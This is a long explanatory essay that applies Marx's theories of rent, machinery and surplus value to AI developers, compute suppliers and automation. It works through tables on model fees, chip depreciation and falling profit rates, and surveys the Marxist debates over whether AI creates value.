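### The waterfall

Marx's theory of land comes close to describing an AI developer. In *Capital Vol. III*, he imagines a country where most factories run on steam and a few on waterfalls. A steam-powered factory spends £100 and sells its product for £115, making the usual profit of £15. A water-powered factory makes the same quantity for £90, because it needs no coal, and also sells it for £115. Its profit is £25, or £10 more than usual.

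The owner of the water-powered factory is like the employer who makes 24 articles a day, except that rivals can copy a better machine but cannot build a waterfall. The £10 therefore recurs every year, and if someone else owns the land, that person can charge £10 a year for its use. The manufacturer keeps £15 and is no worse off than his steam-powered rivals. Marx insisted that the landowner does not create the £10, which would exist even if nobody owned the waterfall. Ownership only lets the landowner "coax this surplus-profit out of the pocket of the manufacturer".

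Who pays the fee for a better production method depends on how many firms can use it. In Marx's example, most factories run on steam and their costs set the price, so the rent on the waterfall does not raise the price of the goods. The rent comes entirely out of the profit of the manufacturer who uses the waterfall. If every firm rents the same method, as in the last row of the table, the fee becomes part of everyone's costs and customers pay it.

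A buyer who wants a 5% return would pay £200 for the waterfall, since £10 is 5% of £200. Marx thought this price strange, because nobody made the waterfall and in his theory it has no value. The price can also disappear while the waterfall stays the same. If a new invention cuts the steam factories' costs from £100 to £90, water power loses its advantage and the waterfall's owner can no longer charge for it. Similarly, a developer whose value depends on having the best model can lose much of that value overnight when a rival releases a new model, even though its own model works as well as before.

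### Is the fee really rent?

Rotta and Teixeira (2018), in *The Commodification of Knowledge and Information*, apply the theory of rent to software, patents, recorded music and data. They start from Marx's view that a product's value depends on the labour needed to reproduce it, however much labour it originally took. Software takes years to write but almost no labour to copy, so they conclude that a copy has no value. Its owner can charge for it only because the law stops other people from copying it. They call this income knowledge-rent and the owners knowledge-lords, and argue that it comes from surplus value produced elsewhere in the economy.

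They also distinguish several kinds of rent, two of which fit the fee example well. A firm with better software than its rivals makes extra profit, as the factory on the waterfall does, until every firm has the same software. The software's owner can still charge for it after that. This income is a monopoly rent, which depends only on users having no cheaper way to get the software. On this account, the developer first takes a share of the early adopters' extra profit and later collects a fee from every user.

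Thousands of firms can use a model at once, unlike a waterfall. The economist Duncan Foley, whose work Rotta and Teixeira discuss, noted that the owner of knowledge can therefore collect rent on the same thing many times over. But a model, unlike a recorded song, uses chips and electricity each time it drafts a letter. Rotta and Teixeira divide the price of a smartphone into a part that pays for making the phone and a part that pays for its design and software. Similarly, only the part of a developer's fee that exceeds the cost of running the model could be rent.

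Other Marxists reject the whole approach. Guido Starosta and Christian Fuchs, whom Rotta and Teixeira answer, argue that the labour of writing software counts towards its value and should be spread across all the copies sold. If a model costs $600 million to build and goes on to draft 300 million letters, each letter carries $2 of building costs, and a developer who charges $2 for it is not collecting rent. The economist Michael Roberts likewise holds that mental labour produces value and surplus value. *A Marxian Political Economy of Big Tech and AI* (Norris and Espinosa) objects that Marx reserved the word "rent" for natural things on which nobody has spent labour. Because people make software, Norris and Espinosa call technology companies' unusually high incomes surplus profits and trace them partly to heavy exploitation of the companies' own workers.

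Much of the disagreement seems to be about what reproducing a model means. For the developer, it means copying a file. A rival without the file has to train its own model, which is very expensive. Rotta and Teixeira's view makes sense from the owner's side, while their critics' view makes more sense from the rival's. The rival's cost determines how high the fee can stay.

The two camps disagree about who ultimately pays. If the fee is rent, developers take surplus value from other firms without adding any, but if it is surplus profit, some of it comes from the developer's own engineers and annotators. Company accounts can't settle this, because they record the same revenue in either case. Rotta estimates that knowledge-rents rose from 7.9% to 17.4% of the income of "unproductive" activities in the United States between 1947 and 2011, but the estimate depends on the assumption that making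 knowledge is unproductive.

Some writers argue that large technology companies have moved the economy beyond capitalism into "techno-feudalism", with users as serfs. *Beyond techno-feudalism* (2026) rejects this for AI and describes the boom as a form of monopoly capitalism driven by finance. The name matters less here than whether owners of leading models can keep their fees up when rivals catch up, which we can check.

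### What has happened to the price

So far they have not. According to the OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. Over the same period, the number of companies developing such models rose from 9 to 47. The OECD also finds that a model usually offers the best performance available at its price for only a few months.

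Marx's theory of the early adopter predicts a steadily falling price if we treat developers as the manufacturers who have to copy the new method or be undercut. Falling prices are hard to reconcile with a lasting rent on any particular model. But the OECD's index measures the price of a token, and agents use far more tokens for each task than chatbots do. If the price of a token falls by 80% and a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. A developer's revenue from each customer can therefore rise while its token prices fall.

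In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economist Luis Garicano and his co-author Saa-Requejo argue that the model owners will keep little of the gain. They point out that a company using a model through a programming interface can switch to another by changing a setting. Facebook could keep its users because their friends were there, but language models don't have this advantage. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also think that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading companies can charge. When they wrote, in the first half of 2026, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens, against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

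The fee formula explains why customers were still paying a price 22 times higher, which might seem to disprove the argument. Suppose an engineer costs a firm $800 a day including the usual profit, and the better model lets the engineer do 5% more than the cheap one. The lead is worth $40 a day. If the better model costs about $24 more per million output tokens, the firm should choose it as long as the engineer uses fewer than about 1.7 million of them a day. A small lead over the free alternative can support a high price when the worker using the model costs the firm a lot, but it supports very little for a claims handler on $6 an hour.

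This makes the size of the gap crucial, and people disagree about it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that leading models are close together and that open ones are near enough to matter. Someone who helped write a proposal they criticise, for a publicly funded European AI laboratory, replied under their essay that Chinese open models seem to be falling further behind. This person cited a May 2026 evaluation by the American standards agency NIST and suggested that some developers' own test results were inflated. If that is right, the most the leaders can charge is rising even as their list prices fall.

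### Developers' accounts

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, but its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). It lost $1.09 per dollar of revenue, compared with $1.50 in the previous quarter. Its costs must have risen from about $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. These figures exclude share-based pay, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

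Anthropic's headline losses are larger, but they appear to be mostly accounting charges. It lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge, according to Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Its operating loss was a little over $8 billion, in line with the figure in Almazora (2026), *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Both figures probably cover the first half of 2026, since revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter and Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in the second. Most of that net loss must also be accounting charges, because the company told investors to expect a second-quarter operating profit of about $559 million, or roughly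 5% of revenue. It expected to return to losses later in the year.

Developers may be charging rent despite losses on this scale. They could be earning a good deal on each letter a model drafts and spending even more on training the next model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo quote an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They compare developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s and needed rescuing in 1980 because it had spent its revenue from the scanner on trying to stay ahead. A developer is like a landowner whose waterfall dries up every year and who has to buy a new one at more than twice the price.

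OpenAI's customers paid $10 billion in the third quarter, but the business cost more than twice that to run, and investors covered the difference. Customers are therefore getting a subsidy, on top of whatever AI saves them, from investors who expect to collect higher fees later. Adopting firms and consumers will keep that money if the investors are wrong, but if they are right, later customers will pay for some of the low prices of 2026 through higher fees.

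Some of the gain also goes to developers' staff. In Jackson and Kanik's model, wages grow faster than the economy for workers whom developers need and AI can't replace, because every other industry has to compete with developers to hire them. OpenAI's $2.6 billion of share-based pay in one quarter, or 26 cents per dollar of revenue, looks like a result of that kind of competition. Part of this pay is probably surplus value in Marx's terms, like part of a chief executive's salary.

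### The suppliers behind the developers

Developers mostly rent their computing from cloud companies. These companies buy chips from Nvidia, which relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Far fewer firms compete at these stages. The OECD brief cites estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip, while three companies had 74% of the cloud market.

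Profit margins differ too. Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025 show an operating profit of about $81 billion on sales of $130 billion, or 62%. Amazon's cloud business made about $40 billion on sales of $108 billion in 2024, or 37%. These figures are nearly two years old and cover more than AI, but both margins are far above the 5% Anthropic made in its best quarter.

Suppliers have something closer to Marx's waterfall than developers do, because rivals can't build advanced chip factories quickly at any price. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection that AI chips would take 60% of the output of TSMC's most sought-after production process in 2026 and 90% in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. Nvidia and the big cloud companies have contracts for that capacity that newcomers can't match. Nvidia and TSMC have rationed their products instead of raising prices until demand fell. Garicano and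 Saa-Requejo think the two companies are holding back to let the market grow, so customers keep some of the rent that Nvidia and TSMC could collect.

Long contracts also mean that suppliers get paid before anyone knows whether developers will make money. Anthropic has committed to $518 billion of computing, which Dina says it largely cannot cancel. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that a filing a month later puts the commitments at $441 billion. The larger figure is about 12 years of revenue at the rate Anthropic expected for the second quarter. If competition keeps fees low, the loss will fall first on the developer's shareholders, and would reach suppliers only if developers could not pay at all.

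The suppliers are also taking risks. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend $660 billion in 2026. Some of these companies also develop models or own shares in developers, so the same firm can earn money from the chips, the cloud computing and the model. The OECD worries that they could use their position in cloud computing to favour their own models. If that drove out independent developers, models that are cheap today might not stay cheap.

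### How much customers keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the total gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. In Marx's example, the owner who charges two shillings a day keeps a third of the saving, or a penny out of each threepence. At the average rate Nordhaus estimated, the owner would keep about a fifteenth of a penny.

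AI developers may do better than that average, which includes countless improvements that nobody could charge for. They own their models, keep the files to themselves, and can cut off customers who do not pay. But the falling prices and heavy losses of 2026 look very much like the history Nordhaus described.

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated users' gains directly by asking Americans how much money they would want in exchange for giving up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they calculated in 2025 that people had received about $97 billion of benefit in the previous year beyond what they paid. Such answers are shaky, since few people have ever had to put a price on a chatbot. But many users pay nothing, and a tool that they use every week is surely worth something to them. Marx's ratio of surplus value to wages leaves out most of this benefit, as it does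 the hours that an AI agent saves on a worker's tax return.

The share that adopting firms will keep is the hardest to predict. In Marx's example, they end up with their usual shilling of surplus value. Highfill and Samuels found that prices have grown more slowly in the industries that use AI most, which suggests that some of the gain is already passing to customers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect adopting firms to keep much more, because they think the difficult part is reorganising the work. They give the example of a tax authority that uses AI to spot suspected fraud. Existing models can already do this, but officials must still justify every decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model does little to speed that up. The United States began spending $27 billion on electronic hospital records in 2009, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day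 filling them in.

Both views can be right, depending on how long rivals take to catch up. An insurer that only buys a subscription can expect its competitors to buy one next month. One that spends three years rebuilding its claims department around the model has something rivals cannot buy, and it may keep its two shillings for years. By Marx's reasoning it will lose them eventually, when the new way of organising the work becomes normal. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that in 2026 agents were still doing only a single-digit percentage of the activity in nearly every business function, so most of this competition is still to come.

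### If one developer pulls ahead

All of this assumes that developers keep competing. Jackson and Kanik compare a competitive AI industry with one that a single company controls. The monopolist charges more, so firms adopt less AI and the economy produces less. The monopolist also hires fewer engineers and researchers, so their wages rise less than they would under competition. Firms replace fewer clerks and customer service staff, so those workers' wages fall less.

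The monopolist's profit is also small at first. Early in adoption, it grows more slowly than the losses of the workers whom AI undercuts, so taxing that profit alone could not replace their lost pay. Later the profit exceeds those losses and could cover them in full.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo see one way for a developer to escape competition, which is to learn from the work customers do with its models. Google beat Microsoft in search through a similar process, as more searches gave better results, which attracted more searches. Coding seems the most likely place for this to happen in AI. But corporate contracts usually forbid developers to train on customers' data. A manufacturer that keeps its designs and records on its own servers withholds the data a developer would need to pull ahead, and so keeps much of its bargaining power over the fee.

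## Why a model does not count as a worker in Marx's theory

A claims handler and a model can draft the same letter for an insurer. In Marx's theory, the handler's salary is variable capital, because the handler can produce more value than the insurer pays in salary. The fee for the model is constant capital, which adds no more than its own value to the policy. This distinction was easier to accept when the machines were looms, and some Marxists now doubt it. Many economists never accepted it.

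### Neither route applies to a model

In Marx's theory, capitalists can raise the rate of surplus value by lengthening the working day or by shortening necessary labour, the hours in which workers produce value equal to their wages. A model earns no wage, so it has no necessary labour, and we can't divide its running time into paid and unpaid hours.

In Marx's theory, the value of labour power depends partly on what workers have come to expect, which is why a worker's wage may cover a holiday. The electricity and replacement chips that a model needs are therefore not equivalent to a worker's means of subsistence. Custom does not increase the amount of electricity a chip needs. Engineers reduce that amount as far as they can, and nobody bargains with them over it.

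Marx would count cheaper electricity as a saving in constant capital, not as a source of relative surplus value, even though it lowers the cost of each letter. In his earlier example, constant capital is £410, wages are £90 and surplus value is £90. If constant capital and the price of the goods both fall by £50, the rate of profit rises from 18% to 20%, but *s/v* is still 100%. Running the model for more hours doesn't produce absolute surplus value, because nobody does unpaid work in those hours. The developer gains by spreading the cost of its chips over more letters. The handlers who use the model and the developer's own staff can still produce both absolute and relative surplus value.

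### Why the chips run all night

The machine in Marx's example runs for 43,800 hours, whether it works 16 hours a day for 7½ years or 8 hours a day for 15. A computer chip running nonstop reaches that total in five years. Companies use a similar lifetime in their accounts. From January 2025, Amazon cut the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, and Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years.

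The table supposes that a chip costs $30,000 and can run for 43,800 hours before it fails.

| Hours of use per day | Years until it fails | Cost per hour if it runs until it fails | Cost per hour if a better chip makes it worthless after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | $0.68 | $3.42 |
| 16 | 7½ | $0.68 | $1.71 |
| 24 | 5 | $0.68 | $1.14 |

If no better chip comes out, the owner pays 68 cents for each hour of use, however many hours a day the chip runs. But if a better chip comes out after three years, an owner who ran the old one eight hours a day has paid three times as much per hour as one who ran it day and night.

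Real chips rarely become worthless so suddenly, because owners can move them to less demanding work. But they do lose value through what Marx called moral depreciation. In his theory, a machine is worth only the labour it would now take to make another like it, or to make the better machine that competes with it. If a new chip costs the same and does twice the work, an old one in perfect condition is worth at most half as much.

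A cotton mill could not run at night without people in it. Marx wrote that machinery would go on producing forever if it did not run into "the weak bodies and the strong wills of its human attendants". Owners who wanted to recover the cost of their machines quickly therefore lengthened the working day. A data centre can run all night with a few technicians, which helps its owner recover the outlay sooner, but so few workers provide little surplus labour. Demand limits its use more than staffing does, because customers send fewer requests while they sleep. Developers fill the gap by training new models and offering discounts on jobs that can wait.

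A trained model is a file and does not wear out, so it loses value only when someone can build an equal or better one for less. In the earlier example, a model costs $600 million to build and drafts 300 million letters, which adds $2 of building costs to each letter. Suppose that after 100 million letters a rival can build an equally good model for $150 million. A new model would add only 50 cents to each letter, and by Marx's rule the old one now adds only 50 cents too. The owner then recovers $100 million from the remaining 200 million letters instead of $400 million, a loss of $300 million, although the model works as well as ever. This gives a developer a strong reason to sell as many letters as it can while its model is new.

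### What a machine adds to the product

In chapter 8, Marx imagines a machine worth £1,000 that lasts 1,000 days. Each day it passes £1 of value to the goods it helps to make. A machine that costs £150 can't add more than £150 over its whole life, however useful it is.

On this view, a machine can save a great deal of labour and still add very little value. Marx used figures from the cotton industry, in which 2½ workers tending 450 spindles spun 366 pounds of cotton into yarn with 150 hours of labour. People with spinning wheels would have needed 27,000 hours. Yarn became cheaper because the other 26,850 hours were no longer necessary, and Marx did not think the spindles created the value of those hours. He wrote that, apart from its wear and fuel, a machine works for nothing, like the forces of nature.

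The same is true of the insurer's model. In the earlier example, its draft cut the handler's work on a letter from 20 minutes to 5, for a fee of about two cents. If an hour of labour adds $50 of value, that fee equals the value added by about a second and a half of labour. In Marx's theory, the model creates no new value to replace what the handler would have added in the 15 minutes saved.

Marx held that machines are not a source of value. According to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2017), owners conclude that they are, because a machine brings its owner extra surplus value until rivals catch up. Marx's claim about machines follows from his decision to measure value in labour time, so someone who rejects that measure needs a separate reason to accept the claim.

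### Putting a robot in the taxi

Wright (2021) defends Marx's conclusion in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, but begins with a thought experiment that seems to refute it. A taxi driver works inside a box where customers can't see who is driving. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that drives the same way and costs the same as the driver's wage. Customers notice no difference. If the company made $60 a day from the driver, it makes $60 a day from the robot, so the robot seems to bring in more than it costs.

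Marx treated labour power differently mainly because it can yield more value than it costs. The taxi example suggests that this is not unique to people, at least in a single firm. A Marxist can reply that the $60 comes from surplus value that workers produce in other firms. In the third volume of *Capital*, competition divides the total surplus value among firms according to their capital, so even a firm without workers can make a profit. But then no single firm's accounts could disprove the theory, and the claim about labour needs other support.

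In a 1997 essay on why machines cannot create value, the philosopher George Caffentzis argued that workers differ from machines because they can withhold their labour, whatever skills a machine might copy. Wright answers that machines also stop when they break down. He argues that a strike explains why a firm produces no value that day, but not where value comes from on other days.

Wright seems right about the origin of value, but workers' ability to refuse still matters to the two routes to surplus value. An employer buys a day of someone's capacity to work, and how much work gets done depends on a struggle over hours, breaks and pace. An insurer that pays for a model by the token buys a definite quantity of text, so there is no such struggle. Renting a chip by the hour is more like hiring a person, because the customer buys capacity and can use better software to produce more letters per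 hour, but nobody loses any rest as a result.

Another common argument is that people make machines, so whatever a machine does is ultimately human work. Wright answers that machines have always helped to make other machines, and that people have never worked without some help from tools or nature. Marx's own account of labour power weakens the argument further. He values it like any other commodity, by the labour that goes into the worker's food, housing and training, so a trained claims handler is in that sense also a product of human work.

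Chips still differ from labour power because firms make chips for profit, while parents don't raise children for profit. The price of a chip already includes its maker's profit, but a wage only has to cover the worker's living costs. This might explain why an employer can get a surplus from labour power. The explanation works only if something stops employers from bidding up wages until the surplus disappears, and in Marx's account that is the reserve army of the unemployed.

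Wright's own solution is to look at how profit changes over time. He argues that Marx was explaining these changes, and that only people can cause them, by working harder or finding better methods. Suppose Uber has switched to robots and Lyft has kept its drivers when more people start ordering restaurant meals at home. Lyft's drivers notice and deliver food between passengers, while Uber's robots go on carrying only passengers, so only Lyft's profit rises. Wright concludes that people can adapt to any kind of production, whereas each machine can do only particular things.

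Ross thinks that Wright badly misrepresents Marx. Whatever Marx meant, Wright's defence depends on what machines can do, and they can do much more now than in 2021. AI agents write software, test ways to make it faster and suggest cheaper methods, all of which Wright would call working smarter. He expected some future machines to produce surplus value for a limited time before they became outdated, and he called them "hybrid capital". If today's agents qualify, the insurer's fee is no longer purely constant capital by Wright's test.

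### Could a machine sell its labour power?

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff question whether Marx should have reserved labour for humans. Dyer-Witheford explains why in Justie's interview *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*. The steam-driven factories Marx knew still employed many workers, so he could think of machines as "dead labour" that only living workers could set in motion. With AI, machines might do most of the work, and the distinction between living and dead labour would then break down.

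According to *Book Review* (Khreiche, 2020), *Inhuman Power* makes this case partly with research on animals and with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's play challenges the idea that only humans are creative. The book's third chapter asks what would happen if a machine had abilities as general as a person's. Dyer-Witheford described the AI of the time as limited to narrow tasks. That description no longer fits models that can draft a legal letter, write a program and analyse a photograph.

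Marx defined labour power as the "mental and physical capabilities existing in a human being". Read literally, this excludes machines, but a sufficiently general machine might have all the same capabilities. He also set two conditions for the sale of labour power. First, the seller must own it and sell it only for a limited time. Second, the seller must have nothing else to sell, because they lack tools, materials and enough to live on while making something. An AI model meets neither condition. Its developer owns it and sells what it produces, and it does not need to work to eat.

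Suppose the law let a general machine own itself, sell its time and pay for its own electricity and repairs. If it ran 24 hours a day and earned back its upkeep in two, its necessary labour would be 2 hours and its surplus labour 22, a rate of surplus value of 1,100%. Cheaper electricity would shorten its necessary labour, as cheaper boots do for a shoemaker. Both of Marx's routes to surplus value would then be possible, if we also accepted that the machine's work creates value. But employers would have little reason to want such laws, because a firm that owns the machine already gets everything it produces. So even a machine with every human ability would not be a wage worker while a firm owned it.

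In *Viewpoint*, Samothrakis (2018) expects intelligent machines to lengthen people's working hours until machines can replace people entirely and reproduce as cheaply as people do. The longer hours would increase absolute surplus value, with machines competing against workers rather than counting as workers themselves.

Other Marxists think that no such machine is coming, or that it would make no difference. Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, identifies living labour with movement, rhythm and rules, and dismisses claims that developers could reach general intelligence by building ever larger models. This dismissal becomes harder to defend as models do a wider range of tasks. Kaps (2026), in *Reflections on Rezgar Akrawi's Article on Artificial Intelligence*, holds that machines create no value on their own, however advanced they become. In Kaps's example,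 software that directs warehouse workers makes their labour faster and more closely controlled, but any new value still comes from the workers. The example describes that warehouse well, but it doesn't settle whether a robot that replaced the workers would create value.

### Compute can be exploited too

The economists John Roemer, Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis raised a more general objection in the early 1980s, based on the generalised commodity exploitation theorem. The theorem holds that profit is possible only if every basic input is exploited. A basic input is one that the production of every good requires, directly or through other goods. It counts as exploited if producing one unit of it uses up less than one unit of it in total, including the amount used to make the other inputs.

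Compute, meaning time on computer chips, can serve as an example. Suppose that producing anything takes compute and labour in the amounts below.

| To produce | Compute used | Labour used |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of compute | 0.6 units | 0.5 hours |
| The goods that an hour's wage buys | 0.3 units | 0.25 hours |

A unit of compute uses 0.6 units directly. It also takes half an hour of labour, and the worker's goods take compute to produce. If *x* is all the compute behind the goods that an hour's wage buys, then

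*x* = 0.3 + 0.25*x*

which gives *x* = 0.4. Half an hour of labour therefore accounts for another 0.2 units, so a unit of compute uses up 0.8 units in all. The economy gets back 0.2 more than it used, and compute is exploited at a rate of 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

The same method works for labour. Producing a unit of compute takes 1.25 hours of labour, including the labour needed to produce the compute used up in the process. The goods that an hour's wage buys therefore take 0.25 + 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.625 hours to produce. Workers do 0.375 hours of surplus labour for every 0.625 hours of necessary labour, so the rate of surplus value is 60%. In an 8-hour day, the worker produces the equivalent of the wage in 5 hours.

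In this economy, every firm can make a profit of about 18% on what it spends. If wages rose until workers could buy 60% more goods, both rates of exploitation would fall to zero, and so would profit. There can be no profit unless employers exploit both labour and compute. We could make the same calculation for oil or corn, so Marx's accounts cannot show that labour is the only source of profit.

The usual Marxist reply is that the theory is about relations between people. The 60% stands for hours that some people work for the benefit of others, when they could have had more rest or more goods instead. Nobody is worse off because of the 25%. Higher wages would lower both rates, but only the workers would be better off. Wright calls this kind of reply dogmatic because it repeats Marx's definition without showing that labour causes profit. Although the reply does not explain where profit comes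 from, it gives a good reason to count in hours of labour when we want to know who gains from AI, since people, unlike chips, can gain or lose.

Cockshott and Renaud (2016) defend labour as the source of value on empirical grounds. They compared it with other possible sources and found that it matches prices best. If they are right, labour is a better unit than corn or oil for describing prices. But a close match would not prove that labour creates profit.

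### The human work inside a model

A model also depends on work that its developer never paid for, because it learns from text that millions of people wrote. Marx came close to describing this in the "Fragment on Machines", a part of the *Grundrisse*. He wrote that the machine takes over the worker's skill and is "itself the virtuoso". He also wrote that machinery gathers up "the general productive forces of the social brain", and that this shared knowledge then appears to belong to capital. He called such knowledge the "general intellect".

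Spence's *Marx against Marx* disputes some readers' view that the Fragment forecasts the knowledge economy. It argues that the Fragment is mainly about fixed capital, such as machines, and that Marx used the idea of general intellect nowhere else. Pasquinelli (2019) adds that by the time of *Capital*, Marx had deliberately replaced the mental labourer with the "collective worker". Marx thought that earlier writers on mental labour had made too much of the gifted inventor and too little of people working together.

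Pasquinelli builds on the idea of the collective worker in a later lecture, *Vectors for Workers* (2025). He takes up Charles Babbage's idea that people first divide a job into simple steps and then build a machine to perform them. Babbage's calculating engine imitated the way Gaspard de Prony had divided the calculation of logarithm tables among many people. In Pasquinelli's view, AI models imitate divided labor in the same way on a world scale. They learn from the small tasks that people do and then perform similar tasks for a fee, so a worker who pays for tokens is buying back an automated part of the job.

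Pasquinelli also thinks that models will continue to depend on people. His evidence is model collapse, in which a model gets worse when it trains on text that other models produced. He concludes that developers must keep finding new human work to train models on. Collapse is a problem for a model that trains only on other models' output, but developers can mix that output with human writing. They can also train models on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models may therefore depend less on new human writing, although much of what they have already learned came from people.

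Marx's theory gives little support to the claim that AI developers exploit the people who wrote their training text. Marx wrote that the law connecting electricity and magnetism cost nothing to use once someone had discovered it, although the telegraph needed expensive equipment. Similarly, a developer can copy text for almost nothing but needs an expensive data centre to train a model on it. The writers also did not sell their labour power to the developer, so the developer did not take surplus value from them as an employer does. The theory does apply to paid annotators, whose wages are variable capital and who can do unpaid surplus labour like other wage workers.

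The writers' claim has to rest on ownership or fairness. For Kaps, the central contradiction of AI is that millions of people produce the knowledge together while a few corporations appropriate the results. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims over pirated copies, but the settlement gave them no share of the income from its models.

If the law let writers withhold their text, they could charge for it as the owner of a waterfall charges a manufacturer. A single author could still charge little, because a model trained without one particular novel works almost as well. A group that controlled most of the novels, or most of the medical journals, could charge much more.

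## What happens to profit when little human labour is left

If models add no new value, as Marx's theory implies, profit should become harder to make as they replace workers. In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx similarly argued that the average rate of profit tends to fall because employers spend a growing share of their money on equipment rather than wages. In standard economics, by contrast, the owners of the machines should receive a larger share of income as machines take over the work.

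The predictions differ partly because Marx and standard economics measure profit differently. In Marx's theory, all profit comes from unpaid hours, so total profit, measured in labour time, can't exceed the hours people work. Standard economics defines profit as the revenue left after costs, whoever or whatever did the work. If an economy made everything without people, surplus value would be zero, but the owners would receive all the income.

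### Song's model of a shrinking workforce

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, turns Marx's side of the argument into a model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any work a person can. Song assumes that it passes its own cost on to the product and adds nothing more. Let *L* be the total amount of work, *a* the share of it that firms have automated, *f* the value that a unit of labour creates and *w* its wage. Surplus value is then

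*s* = (*f* − *w*)(1 − *a*)*L*

which shrinks in step with the workforce. The capital that firms lay out has three parts: existing equipment worth *c₀*, AI that costs *m* for each automated unit of work, and the remaining wages. The rate of profit is

*r* = *s* / [*c₀* + *maL* + *w*(1 − *a*)*L*]

The table takes *f* = 2, *w* = 1, *L* = 100, *c₀* = 50 and *m* = 0.2. These figures are not Song's.

| Share of work automated | Surplus value | Wages | Equipment and AI | Rate of profit |
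|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 60 | 45% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 68 | 13% |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 69.8 | 1.4% |

Each firm still has a good reason to automate, because it replaces a wage of 1 with AI that costs 0.2 and earns extra surplus value while its rivals use the old method. The loss appears only when all firms have automated, and no single firm can prevent it by holding back. In Song's equations, more automation lowers the rate of profit however cheap AI becomes. Even if AI were free, the rate at 90% automation would be only 17%.

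Employers could try to get more out of the workers who remain. If, at 90% automation, they doubled the working day without paying for the extra hours, the rate of profit would rise from 13% to 38%. If they kept the old day but the things workers buy became free, so that wages fell to nothing, the rate would rise to 29%. Doing both would raise it to 59%, still below the 67% they started with. In this model, Marx's two routes can slow the fall in profit but can't fully offset the loss of workers.

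Song shows that human labour falls only if firms automate faster than new kinds of work appear. If half of all work is automated and the share rises by 2 percentage points in a year, total work has to grow by about 4% to keep everyone employed. If 90% is already automated, the same rise removes a fifth of the remaining jobs, so total work would have to grow by about 25%.

Song also runs the model over time, with total work growing 1% per period and the rate of surplus value fixed at 120%. The rate of profit starts at 86% and rises to 92% by period 26, while firms automate almost nothing. AI becomes as cheap as labour in period 31. By period 40, firms have automated 88% of the work and the rate of profit has fallen to 25%. By period 49, they have automated 99% and the rate of profit is below 5%.

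The weak point is that Song keeps the existing equipment at the same value throughout the run, although AI that does nearly all the work would presumably also make buildings and machinery cheaper to produce. If the equipment and AI in the table cost a tenth as much by the time firms have automated 90% of the work, 6.8 instead of 68, the rate of profit would be 60% instead of 13%. Marx knew that cheaper equipment counteracts the fall in the rate of profit. Whether it can prevent the fall altogether is a much older dispute. Automated firms also have another way to stay profitable.

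### Profit from other firms' workers

A reader of a socialist magazine asked how a "lights-out" factory, which has no workers, could make a profit if only labour creates surplus value. The magazine's column *Cooking the Books 2* answered that this was an extreme case of something Marx had covered. In his account, owners move their capital towards the industries with the highest returns until returns are roughly equal everywhere. Such a factory therefore earns about the average rate of return on its capital, out of surplus value produced elsewhere.

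The economist Branko Milanović applied this to AI in a 2026 essay, *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*. He agrees that profit would vanish if automated production took over the entire economy. But he expects automation to create demand for services that people do better, or that customers prefer to get from a person, such as nursing, coaching and fine cooking. Machines might replace thousands of ordinary teachers and make an excellent one more valuable. These trades need little equipment and many workers, so they produce a lot of surplus value, some of which goes to the owners of automated firms.

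Milanović gives no figures, but a simple example with two sectors illustrates the mechanism. Each has a capital of 100 and a rate of surplus value of 100%.

| Sector | *c* | *v* | Surplus value produced | Value of the goods | Profit received | Price of the goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 95 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 42.5 | 142.5 |
| Labour-intensive | 20 | 80 | 80 | 180 | 42.5 | 142.5 |
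| Whole economy | 115 | 85 | 85 | 285 | 85 | 285 |

Together the sectors make 85 of surplus value on 200 of capital, so each earns a 42.5% profit. The automated sector's workers produced only 5 of its 42.5 of profit. The rest reaches it through prices, because its goods sell for 37.5 more than their value and the labour-intensive goods for 37.5 less. Without the labour-intensive sector, the rate of profit would be 5%.

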